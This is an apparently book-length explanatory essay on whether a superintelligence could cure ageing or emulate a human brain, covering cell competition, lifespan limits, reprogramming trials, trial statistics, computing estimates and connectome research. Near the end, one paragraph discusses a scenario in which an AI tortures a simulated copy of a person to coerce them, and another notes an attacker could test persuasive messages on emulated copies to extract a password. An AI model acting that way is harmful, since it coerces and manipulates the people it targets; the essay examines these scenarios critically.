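The second law of thermodynamics does not make ageing inevitable, contrary to an old argument. Under the law, disorder never decreases in an isolated system, but a body is an open system, which takes in food and oxygen and gives off heat and waste. It can reduce its own disorder by adding more disorder to its surroundings, just as a refrigerator cools its contents by warming the kitchen. The second law doesn't stop a single cell from growing into a child, and it can't explain why a mouse is old at two while a naked mole-rat, a rodent of similar size, is still healthy at twenty.

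A more careful version of the argument is that molecules jostle at random, so every repair process makes mistakes. That is true, but the mistakes need not build up if the body gets rid of faulty cells as fast as they appear. In 2017 the evolutionary biologists Paul Nelson and Joanna Masel argued that no body can do this forever. Their paper, *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging*, reasons roughly as follows:

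1. Cells pick up mutations over time, and most mutations that have any effect are harmful.
2. Some mutations make a cell sluggish. Others turn it into a "cheat", which grows well but stops doing its share of work for the body. Cancer is the extreme case.
3. If cells compete strongly with each other, healthy cells replace sluggish ones, but cheats spread too. If they compete weakly, cheats spread more slowly but sluggish cells accumulate.
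4. Nothing else removes both kinds of cell, so the body declines either way.

There is good evidence that cells mutate and that some mutants spread. In more than a tenth of people over 70, the descendants of one mutated stem cell make up a noticeable share of the blood, which raises the risk of leukaemia and heart disease. A recent review, *How and why does aging occur?*, describes the same two ways a body can age, through cells that lose their vigour or cells that keep it but contribute less. *Fisher Information and the Dynamics of Multicellular Ageing* likewise treats cell division as a form of repair that also allows harmful mutations.

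The claim that competition between cells must eventually do harm is less certain. *Cancer as a disease of old age* reports that flies lived longer when researchers strengthened this competition and aged early when they disrupted it. But flies live for only a few weeks, which gives cheats little time to spread. Better evidence comes from the human oesophagus, where cells with mutations in the NOTCH1 gene take over much of the lining by old age. Experiments in mice suggest that these mutations slow the growth of tumours, so the cells that win are not always harmful.

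The weakest step is assuming that nothing else removes bad cells, because bodies already have other defences. The lining of the gut depends on a small number of long-lived stem cells, and most of their descendants fall off within about a week, taking any new mutations with them. *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution* argues that such arrangements hold back harmful competition between cells. They don't stop it completely, because the stem cells also mutate.

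Doctors already replace a patient's blood-forming stem cells when they transplant bone marrow. A superintelligence might store some of a person's cells, read their DNA, discard the flawed cells and grow replacements from the rest. Nelson and Masel's model describes cells competing inside a body and doesn't cover someone outside choosing which cells to keep. So even if the model is right, it doesn't rule out every route to a cure. Joshua Mitteldorf and Gregory Fahy also disputed the model's conclusion in a 2018 letter, *Questioning the inevitability of aging*. Nelson and Masel replied that ageing was still inevitable.

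Their argument also leaves open how fast a body must decline. If a line of cheating cells starts as one cell in a million and gains 20% a year on its neighbours, it will match them in number after about 76 years. If a treatment cut that advantage to 10%, the cheating cells would take 145 years to catch up, and at 1% they would take almost 1,400. Ageing could be inevitable in Nelson and Masel's sense even if people lived for thousands of years.

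### Claimed limits on lifespan

Other researchers have tried to find a maximum lifespan in data on people. Pyrkov and colleagues studied how quickly the body recovers from disturbances such as an infection. They used blood counts and death records from a large American health survey to build a formula that converts a person's blood counts into a single measure of their risk of dying. They applied it to 407 fairly healthy Russians aged 40 to 90, who had each had 10 to 20 blood tests over about three years.

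A person's number fluctuates but tends to return to its usual level. The return took about two weeks for people around 40 and more than eight weeks for people around 90. The recovery rate, which is one divided by the recovery time, fell in a roughly straight line with age. Pyrkov and colleagues extended the line and found that it reached zero between the ages of 120 and 150, when the body would never recover from a disturbance. They saw a similar decline in recovery rate in the daily step counts of 4,815 people who wore fitness bands.

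The agreement between blood counts and step counts suggests that the loss of resilience is real, but the age limit depends on extending a line far beyond the data. Nobody in the group with repeated blood tests was older than 90. If recovery takes two weeks at 40 and eight weeks at 90, a straight line through the recovery rates (one divided by the recovery time) reaches zero at about 107, an age that many people have already passed. Pyrkov and colleagues also give recovery times of three to six weeks. If those were the values at 40 and 90, the line would reach zero at 140, so small differences in the measurements can move the limit by decades.

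The "absolute limit of human lifespan" that Pyrkov and colleagues report applies to people who have had no treatment for ageing itself. They conclude that curing individual diseases won't raise the maximum much, but that treating the ageing process might. They say they know of no law of nature that rules out such a treatment.

In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century* (2024), Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined death records from Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived people. *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, a summary by Olshansky's university, UIC, reports that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by only six and a half years on average since 1990. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 can expect to reach 100, according to Scientific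 American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.

These records show that doctors have already prevented most early deaths in these countries, and that further progress against individual diseases adds less and less time to our lives, as we would expect from Gompertz's law. But they contain no information about treatments that slow ageing, because nobody in them received one that is known to work. Olshansky himself describes the limit as "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and hopes that research on ageing will break it.

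Past attempts to set a limit also have a poor record. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* reports that in the 1960s, after medicine had largely defeated infectious diseases in rich countries, many people thought death rates had little further to fall. Progress against heart disease proved them wrong. Life expectancy is still rising in the leading regions, such as northern Italy and parts of Spain and Switzerland. This is a good reason not to treat a slowdown as a biological limit, though it doesn't show that the next improvement will come.

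### Animals that age slowly or not at all

Some animals show that parts of a cure are possible. The hydra, a freshwater animal about a centimetre long, shows no sign of ageing in the laboratory. In 2015 Ralf Schaible and colleagues reported on 2,256 hydras that they had watched for a combined 10,000 years or more. Their death rates were low and did not rise with age. The study could have missed very slow ageing, but it shows that an animal's death rate need not rise noticeably with age.

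However, a hydra stays young by replacing nearly all its cells every few weeks, and it has no brain. People could perhaps replace their blood, skin and liver cells in a similar way. Replacing neurons is different, because a person's memories seem to depend on how particular neurons connect. If a disease has destroyed those connections, a superintelligence might grow healthy new neurons and make the person young again, but it would have no record of what the old ones stored, so the person might not get those memories back.

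Bowhead whales are mammals like us, with far more cells than people, and some live for more than 200 years. Greenland sharks live for at least 272. A 2018 analysis of more than 3,000 naked mole-rats found no rise in their death rate with age, though researchers had followed few of them into extreme old age. The whales and sharks show that a complex body can last much longer than ours. But none of these animals shows that a human body could, because each species evolved to develop differently from the embryo onwards, and a treatment would have to change people who are already adults.

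The germ line, the chain of cells that produces eggs and sperm, is the best evidence that living cells can become young again. Every person descends from an unbroken line of dividing cells more than three billion years old, yet a 40-year-old's baby starts life young. Soon after fertilisation, the embryo resets many of the chemical marks that control which genes are active. But the germ line also depends on the death of many embryos with serious faults, which leaves healthier ones to continue the line. A treatment for ageing can't rely on this kind of selection, because it has to keep the same patient alive.

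Slower ageing therefore has the best support from nature, since some other mammals already age more slowly than humans. Stopping ageing in an animal with a brain is less certain, and there is no natural example of an old mammal whose whole body becomes young again.

### Treatments in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can slow ageing in laboratory animals, but the effect tends to shrink in longer-lived ones. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. The gains are smaller in mice. In 2025 a team in Germany reported that combining two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, lengthened the lives of mice by about 30%. There is no comparable result in people. A trial of low weekly doses of rapamycin, also published in 2025, found no significant change in its main measure, the fat around the organs, after 48 weeks.

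The most ambitious approach is *partial reprogramming*. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult cell into something like an embryonic one. This change would be disastrous inside a body, since a nerve cell that loses its identity stops working and may become cancerous. Researchers therefore leave out the gene most strongly linked to cancer and switch on the other three for a limited time. They hope to restore a youthful pattern of gene activity without changing the cell's type.

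The first human trial of this method began in 2026. Life Biosciences (2026), an American company, is testing a treatment called ER-100 on people with damaged optic nerves. A doctor injects a harmless virus carrying the three genes into one eye, and the patient takes an antibiotic for eight weeks to keep the genes switched on. The trial will follow up to 18 people, 12 with glaucoma and 6 with a condition sometimes called an eye stroke, for up to five years (Medindia, *Can Cellular Rejuvenation Therapy Restore Sight in Glaucoma Patients?*). The company started with the eye because it is fairly isolated, so any harm should stay there (Refractor, *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*).

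On 8 October 2026 the company announced results for the first three patients, all with glaucoma. None had a serious side effect during the eight weeks. In two of them, at least 28% of the points in a standard visual field test improved by more than 4 decibels, so at those points the patients could see a light less than half as bright as before. An independent safety board recommended tripling the dose.

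The safety result is encouraging, but a test in three patients can reveal only common problems that appear quickly, and a cancer might take years to develop. The improvement in sight is weak evidence because the trial has no untreated group, patients often do better on this test with practice, and readings from damaged parts of the eye can easily vary by more than 4 decibels between visits. The News International's *FDA clears first age-reversal gene therapy trial for vision loss* reports that the company is now testing higher doses and expects to finish the main part of the trial in May 2027.

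David Sinclair, who co-founded Life Biosciences, says in a company announcement that ageing comes largely from lost information about which genes should be active, "not irreversible damage". Success in the eye would support this claim for one kind of cell. But reprogramming doesn't correct mutations in DNA or bring back dead cells, so it could not be a complete cure on its own. The evidence that reprogramming lengthens life comes from animals. In 2024 a team treated very old mice with the same three genes and doubled the median time they had left. Because the mice were already so old, this added only about nine weeks, or 7% of their whole lifespan.

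AI has already helped to improve the proteins these genes produce. In 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences announced that a specialised language model had redesigned two of them, SOX2 and KLF4. SOX2 has 317 amino acids, so there are about 10⁴¹² possible proteins of the same length, far too many to test one by one. More than 30% of the model's suggestions for SOX2 worked better than the natural protein at switching on markers of reprogramming. The best combinations of redesigned proteins produced more than 50 times as much of these markers as the natural proteins did. This is good evidence that AI can find better tools for biologists. However, the companies measured full reprogramming of cells in a dish. In a person, the difficulty is stopping reprogramming in time, so making it faster doesn't necessarily make it safer.

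### What AI company leaders forecast

The leaders of AI companies expect far more than these results show. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests that AI might help double the human lifespan to about 150 within five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. Sam Altman of OpenAI put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which aims more modestly to add ten healthy years to people's lives.

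Amodei argues that doubling the human lifespan would be in line with history, because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century. He acknowledges that the methods would have to be different, since much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood. Under Gompertz's law, adult death rates double about every eight years of age. For half of today's 40-year-olds to reach 150, medicine would have to slow that doubling to about every 25 years or make the rates more than 200 times lower at every age, and it came close to neither in the last century.

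Amodei could still be right, because a superintelligence might find a treatment unlike any that people have tried. But his forecast relies on discoveries that nobody can yet describe, and the people making such forecasts have a commercial interest in high expectations of AI. It would take more than a century to see whether today's 40-year-olds live to 150. Within ten years, researchers could see only whether a treatment had lowered death rates or changed something that predicts them.

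### How long a trial would take

Suppose a superintelligence has designed a treatment that it expects to cut death rates by 20%. Researchers give it to half of a large group of volunteers, chosen at random, and a placebo to the other half. What determines whether the trial can detect the difference is the number of deaths, not the number of volunteers. A standard formula gives the number required:

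deaths = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

Here r is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the placebo group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the treatment does nothing, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size r. If the treatment cuts the death rate by 20%, r is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 deaths.

If the volunteers are in their early seventies, about 2% of those on the placebo will die in the first year. A trial would take about nine years to reach 630 deaths with 3,000 people, three years with 10,000, and one year with 35,000. A superintelligence with enough money and public trust could therefore shorten the trial by recruiting more people.

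Adding volunteers can't shorten the time the treatment needs to act. In a trial with a million people, 630 would die within about two weeks. But if the treatment takes three years to affect the risk of death, those deaths would be split almost evenly between the two groups, and researchers could learn nothing from them about its benefits.

A treatment that slows ageing would take especially long to show its full effect. Suppose it makes death rates double every ten years instead of every eight. After three years, the treated group's death rate would be only about 5% lower than the placebo group's, and after about 13 years it would be 20% lower. A larger trial could detect the difference earlier, but detecting a 5% reduction requires about 12,000 deaths, so the trial would need several hundred thousand people. Even then, researchers would have to assume that the gap would keep growing.

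A treatment that quickly reversed ageing would be much easier to test. If it gave 80-year-olds the death rates of 72-year-olds within a few months, it would halve their risk of dying, and a trial could detect this after about 65 deaths. A trial with 1,000 people could reach that number in about two years. A superintelligence may therefore need less time to prove that a treatment works if the treatment is better. Rare or delayed side effects would still take longer to find.

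An AI could immediately search medical records for the effects of drugs that people already take, but the results can be misleading. A 2014 study of British patients suggested that people with diabetes who took metformin, a common drug, outlived people without diabetes. This made metformin a leading candidate for treating ageing, but a later Danish study did not find the same advantage. A newly designed treatment would have no records to search.

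### Could biomarkers replace deaths?

Researchers could avoid the long wait if they could measure ageing directly. A *biomarker* is a measurement, such as blood pressure, used as a stand-in for a person's health. Ageing clocks combine many biomarkers, often proteins in the blood or chemical marks on DNA, to estimate how old a body appears to be. If a treatment lowered this estimate within months, and such a drop reliably predicted fewer deaths later, a trial could finish in a year or less.

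Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a deadly lung disease. In *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (2026), Eleanor Garth reports that six clocks that estimate biological age from proteins gave younger readings in a trial of the drug. But the patients were ill, and illness can make a clock read older. Garth points out that it is hard to tell whether the drug slowed their ageing or only treated their lungs. A trial in healthy people would help, as would clocks based on organs that the disease doesn't affect.

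A biomarker may also improve while lasting damage remains. In Pyrkov and colleagues' data, people who had given up smoking had the same average score on the blood-based measure of risk as people who had never smoked, yet a former smoker's risk of lung cancer stays high for years. Partial reprogramming directly changes the chemical marks on DNA that many clocks measure, so such a clock could show a younger age even if the patient were no healthier.

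Medicine has made this mistake before. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, the drugs did suppress the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate.

To trust an ageing clock, researchers would need to check, across several treatments, whether changes in the clock predict changes in the death rate. They can't do this yet, because no treatment has been shown to lower human death rates by slowing ageing. A superintelligence might understand the biology well enough to choose better biomarkers, and short-lived animals could provide some early tests. But the first treatments would probably still need long trials that count deaths. If those trials succeeded, later treatments that work in a similar way could be tested using the biomarkers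 instead and reach patients much sooner.

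## Could a superintelligence simulate a human brain?

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows a system of that size to do everything a brain does. It is less clear whether a computer could imitate one in detail, and Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligence might not be able to "upload human brains". The answer depends on the task. Building a working model of a typical human brain looks possible, though nobody knows how much detail it would need. Copying a particular person would also require measurements that nobody can yet make. Forecasting exactly what that person will do over the next month is almost certainly impossible.

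### A typical brain, a particular person and an exact forecast

An emulator is a program that makes one computer behave like another, such as an old games console. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) applies the idea to brains. A simulation only has to reproduce a brain's outward behaviour, while an emulation also has to reproduce the internal processes that cause it, at some chosen level of detail.

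*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

A diary contains too little information to reconstruct its writer's brain. Someone who wrote 1,000 words a day for fifty years would produce about 18 million words, or roughly 200 million bits at ten bits per word. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections, and the strength of each may hold a few bits. A superintelligence could learn a great deal about a person from their writing, but it could not work out most of what they remember.

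A model of a typical brain avoids this problem because it doesn't need anyone's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom would count it as a success if it showed the full range of behaviour and learning ability typical of our species. An emulation of a particular person would also have to keep most of that person's memories and skills. They suggest that someone who knew an animal should be able to recognise its emulation.

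An emulation passes either test if it does something the original might have done. It doesn't have to do exactly what the original goes on to do, since even two copies of the same brain would soon behave differently if different random events happened inside them. The third task, predicting what the original will actually do, is much harder.

### How much computing a brain needs

The best-known recent estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, who consulted more than 30 experts. Neurons communicate by electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a *synapse*, a junction with another neuron, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. In the simplest model this is a single addition, so the total is

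FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike

With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second at each synapse and one operation per spike, simulating a brain would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Some older estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times per second, but the brain could not supply enough energy for that. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

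Real neurons are more complicated than this. The effect of a spike builds up and fades over several milliseconds, the branches of a neuron may do their own processing, and synapses change as the brain learns. After considering such complications, Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

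One argument for an upper limit on the brain's computing uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more steps than that. Carlsmith finds this argument persuasive but not conclusive. The limit also applies only to the brain's own computing. Simulating a brain in detail could take far more, just as tracking every molecule in a pocket calculator would take vastly more computing than the calculator does.

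Carlsmith's figures are therefore estimates of the computing power needed to match what a brain can do, by any method. An emulation also has to reproduce how the brain does it, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take at various levels of detail. They multiplied the number of things to track by the operations needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. For a model of every molecule, this is 10²⁵ molecules × 1,000 operations per update × 10¹⁵ updates per second, or 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

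The largest data centres of 2026 use about a gigawatt, which supports roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s with servers like the DGX H100. The table compares this with Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain at normal speed.

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Gigawatt data centres needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | a millionth of one |
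| Spikes of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | a thousandth of one |
| Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10 |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| States of groups of proteins as well | 10²⁷ | 1 million |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 10²² |

These figures are rough. Carlsmith points out that Sandberg and Bostrom's own method seems to give 10¹⁹ for the second row, not 10¹⁸. But a tenfold error matters little when the first and last rows differ by a factor of 10²⁸.

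A shortage of computing power would slow an emulation down without making it impossible. If it needed 10²⁵ FLOP/s and ran on a single gigawatt data centre, simulating one day of brain activity would take about 27 years. For simpler models, memory is a bigger problem than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single modern chip can supply, but several times more memory than the chip has. If each human neuron needed as much computation and memory as a mouse neuron, a human brain would need the speed of a few hundred chips and the memory of several thousand. Those chips would be only about 1% of a gigawatt data centre, though human neurons may need more memory each because many of them have more connections.

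We know the physical limits on computing much more precisely than we know what a brain emulation requires. Even an emulation that tracked every molecule would stay within the limit on speed, since a computer weighing about a thousand tonnes could run it in real time at Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter. If that computer erased one bit at every logical step, it would release at least 3 × 10²⁵ watts of heat, about 8% of the Sun's output. That would be impossible on Earth, but a reversible or much slower computer would release less. Whether physics prevents brain emulation therefore depends mainly on how much detail the emulation needs.

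### Which details matter?

Programmers can predict what a program will do without calculating the currents inside the chip, because small variations in the currents don't change the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this *scale separation*. Where it exists, a model can leave out the smaller-scale events and still be accurate. Turbulent fluids lack it, so small eddies can change large ones. If the brain lacked it at every scale, whole-brain emulation would be infeasible.

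In 2007 Sandberg and Bostrom held a workshop on brain emulation and informally polled the participants. Most thought emulation would require a level of detail between the spikes of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals, which corresponds to 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s in the table. Two expected less detail to be enough, and two thought at least the first emulations might have to track groups of proteins. This is weak evidence, because people who attend a workshop on emulation are probably more optimistic about it than other neuroscientists.

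Chaos in the brain might mean that a simulation needs much more detail. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though they don't always. They argue that there may be no simple model of a chaotic neuron that is good enough, in which case an emulation would have to track the neuron's proteins. If the proteins also amplified smaller disturbances, the emulation might have to calculate the quantum behaviour of atoms. Emulating a brain on an ordinary computer could then be "wildly more difficult" than people expect, or even impossible.

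A model might only need to produce the same patterns of activity as a chaotic neuron, about as often as the neuron does, rather than follow the neuron's exact path. Climate models treat weather this way. This approach would fail if the brain has the kind of chaos whose statistics also change unpredictably. Nobody knows whether it does, or whether that would affect behaviour.

Synapses are so unreliable that the brain probably doesn't depend on exactly what each one does. Some pass on a signal less than one time in ten when a spike arrives, and which spikes succeed is partly random. Noise also limits how precise a model has to be. The neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated that random fluctuations leave only about a hundred distinguishable levels of a neuron's voltage, which a computer can represent with seven bits. So the brain's use of continuous quantities is not a serious obstacle to simulating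 it on a digital computer.

A superintelligence could use experiments, not just theory, to work out how much detail a brain emulation needs. It could emulate a very small brain in great detail, check that the emulation behaved like the animal, and then remove one kind of detail at a time until the behaviour changed. The results might not all carry over to human brains, but they would narrow the range of possible answers, which theory has left almost completely open.

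### Penrose's objection

Roger Penrose argues that no amount of detail would be enough because human understanding depends on physics that no computer can simulate. Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some statement unproved, and Penrose argues that mathematicians can nevertheless see that the statement is true. He concludes that they don't think by following such rules. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have suggested that the relevant physics takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

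Most logicians and philosophers who have studied this argument reject it. The unprovable statement is certain to be true only if the rules are consistent, and people can't be sure that the rules governing their own reasoning are consistent. The physics is doubtful too. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states the theory needs would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, ten billion times faster than neurons signal. Supporters reply that something in the cell may protect these states, but there is no good evidence that it does.

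Even if thinking did rely on quantum effects, a large enough quantum computer could imitate it. But Penrose's conclusion requires new physics that no computer, including a quantum one, can calculate. If he were right, no program could emulate a brain, though a superintelligence might still build a device that used the same physics. Sandberg and Bostrom note that if attempts at emulation kept failing for no other apparent reason, that would be some evidence for a view like his. Attempts have failed so far, but a lack of data can explain the failures.

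### Worms, flies and mice

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. In 1986, after some fifteen years of work, John White and colleagues published a map of all their connections, known as a *connectome*. Computers have long been fast enough to run a simple model of 300 neurons, yet nobody has built one that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations. In 2024, one of the better attempts, BAAIWorm, crawled in a realistic zigzag and showed some basic responses to sensory input, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as an important initial success.

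The main problem is that a connectome shows which neurons are connected but not all the ways they affect each other. The worm's neurons also communicate using more than 300 small molecules called neuropeptides, which can drift to cells they aren't directly connected to. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by stimulating neurons with light and watching how the others responded. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, partly because some molecules travel outside the synapses.

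Data on the worm's brain activity are also limited, because researchers can record only about half of its neurons at once, usually for a few minutes. A superintelligence could design better experiments, but it couldn't work out the missing facts from the connectome alone unless the connectome contained them.

The worm's history doesn't prove that emulation is impossible, because few people have tried it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are directly trying to emulate brains. A larger brain may also be easier to emulate in some ways. For example, most of the worm's neurons don't seem to fire spikes, while neurons in the human cortex do, and a spike is a simpler signal to model.

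Progress with the fruit fly has been faster. In 2024 a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult female's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues turned it into a model in which each neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. When they switched on the neurons that sense sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. That result is impressive for such a simple model, but the model had no body, did not learn, and left out most of the chemical signalling that makes the worm so difficult to simulate.

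Researchers can sometimes infer missing details of a circuit from its function. Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of part of the fly's visual system, without knowing how strong the connections were. A computer adjusted the unknown values until the network could detect motion. The activity of its neurons then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. A superintelligence might be much better at this kind of inference. But the method requires knowing what the circuit does, and nobody knows that for most circuits in the human brain.

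Researchers have mapped only small samples of mammal brains in comparable detail. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. Software identified about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in the sample, though people had checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Before mapping the tissue, the team recorded the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos. Members of the project used recordings like these to train a neural network that predicts how neurons in the visual cortex will respond to new videos. The network learned from the neurons' activity and not from their wiring, so it is a good simulation of part of a brain but not an emulation.

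Some teams have run models with nearly as many neurons as a human brain to test whether the hardware can handle a model that size. Nobody expects these models to think, because their neurons are simplified and their connections don't come from a scan of a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues rated brain models of five species, including humans, on ten measures of realism. No model did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

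A model of a typical human brain may not require a complete scan. A superintelligence could combine partial data from many people, fill gaps with general rules about how neurons connect, and let the model learn from experience as a child does. The model would not have to match any particular person, but its errors would have to be small enough for it to work. Nobody has shown that this would succeed, though no known limit rules it out.

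### Scanning a particular person

A scan of one person has to capture what distinguishes that brain from others, and the only methods that can now image every synapse destroy the tissue. Researchers preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The largest human sample so far is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. By 2025 researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

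At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). The best compression methods might shrink them by a factor of up to 128, to about 20 exabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation tracking the voltages in each part of every neuron would take up about 10,000 terabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth the size of the original images. Software could therefore process the images in batches and delete each batch afterwards, but any important detail it missed would be lost.

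The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in today's money for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes than those of a young fish. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

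AI can reduce part of this cost. Checking the software's tracing used to take most of the effort, but newer AI methods have cut the cost of checking to about that of taking the images. A superintelligence that did the checking for free would therefore only halve the remaining cost. To save much more, it would have to build faster or cheaper microscopes. It would not have to hurry, because the preserved tissue can be stored for years.

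Electron microscopes also miss much of what the worm experiments showed to be important. They show the size of a synapse, which roughly indicates its strength, but very little about which receptors and other proteins it contains. A newer method called expansion microscopy makes the tissue swell so that researchers can see fine details with an ordinary light microscope. They can also label particular proteins. Researchers have used it to image whole mouse brains quickly, though not yet at the resolution needed to trace every connection. Nobody knows how many kinds of protein a scan would have to record.

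A scan records the brain's structure but not what it was doing when the person died, so an emulation might also lack memories of the last minutes or hours of life. It would probably keep older memories. Some people have fallen into icy water, lost all measurable brain activity for a time and then recovered with their personality intact. This suggests that long-term memories are stored in the brain's structure and don't depend on continuous activity.

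Reading a living brain in the same detail is much harder. Medical scanners that measure brain activity average over many thousands of neurons. Researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once in mice, or roughly 1% of the brain, by shining light on the surface. But light scatters too much in brain tissue to give clear images deep inside. X-rays pass through the skull, but seeing details of about ten nanometres would take millions of times the lethal dose of radiation. These obstacles rule out only particular instruments, and a superintelligence might try another approach, such as sending tiny devices through the blood vessels to examine neurons up close. Nobody has shown whether such devices could work without harming the brain.

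In Roberts's scenario, an AI tortures a simulated copy of someone to get its way. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s were enough for an emulation, a gigawatt data centre could run a million simulated people, so the AI could have enough computing power. But it would first need a detailed scan of the victim's brain, which it could not get over the internet. Without a scan, it could build a copy only from what the victim had written, said or done, and the copy would lack most of the victim's memories.

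### What a perfect copy could not predict

Even an emulation that captured everything important about a person could not forecast their behaviour exactly for long, because very small events in the brain can have large effects. In one experiment, stimulating a single neuron in a rat's brain sometimes changed how the animal responded. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues found that one extra spike in a neuron in a rat's cortex caused about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it was connected to. If each of those had the same effect, the disturbance would grow to about 17 million spikes after five steps, in well under a second.

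Other neurons dampen this growth, so the brain doesn't have a seizure. But the exact pattern of spikes soon differs from what it would have been, and random events inside synapses constantly start new disturbances. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex must rely mainly on signals that survive this noise, such as average firing rates. Forecasting the exact spikes is therefore hopeless, but a faithful emulation is more plausible, because it can get individual spikes wrong as long as it gets the averages right.

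Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation is good enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Suppose that someone in a particular state of mind would choose tea over coffee 70% of the time, with noise in the brain determining the choice. A faithful emulation would also choose tea 70% of the time, but because its noise would be independent of the person's, the two would make the same choice only 58% of the time. A second copy of the person's actual brain would do no better, so the mismatch is not a fault in the emulation.

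The way to forecast a choice is to run the emulation many times and predict the most common result. This is right 70% of the time, and even a superintelligence could not do better without measuring the noise as it happens. Over ten independent choices of this kind, the chance of predicting every one correctly is about 3%. Many human decisions are much less evenly balanced. For example, we can predict without emulating a brain that most people who have a job will go to work on Monday.

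A long forecast would also have to include everything that will happen to the person, such as the weather, a phone call from a friend or a delayed train. Each of these has its own prediction horizon, and one unexpected conversation may change the rest of a day. The forecast can also fail if the person hears it and deliberately does the opposite, just as the program Contrary does the opposite of what Halts predicts.

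An attacker could still benefit from an emulation that predicted only the odds of each response. The attacker could try a thousand versions of a message on copies of an official and send the one that most often persuaded the copies to reveal a password.

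## How can specific capabilities be forecast, and what follows for judging risk?

The known limits leave most capabilities undecided, so Genewein and colleagues propose measuring what AI systems can do as they grow, extrapolating from the results, and using theory as a supplement. Researchers can already predict average performance on tests fairly well this way, though extrapolations soon become very uncertain. To forecast a single achievement, such as reversing ageing, they also have to study the task itself.

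### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a formula that researchers fit to the results of small AI models and use to predict the results of larger ones. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it does this. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls in a regular way as the computation C used in training grows:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

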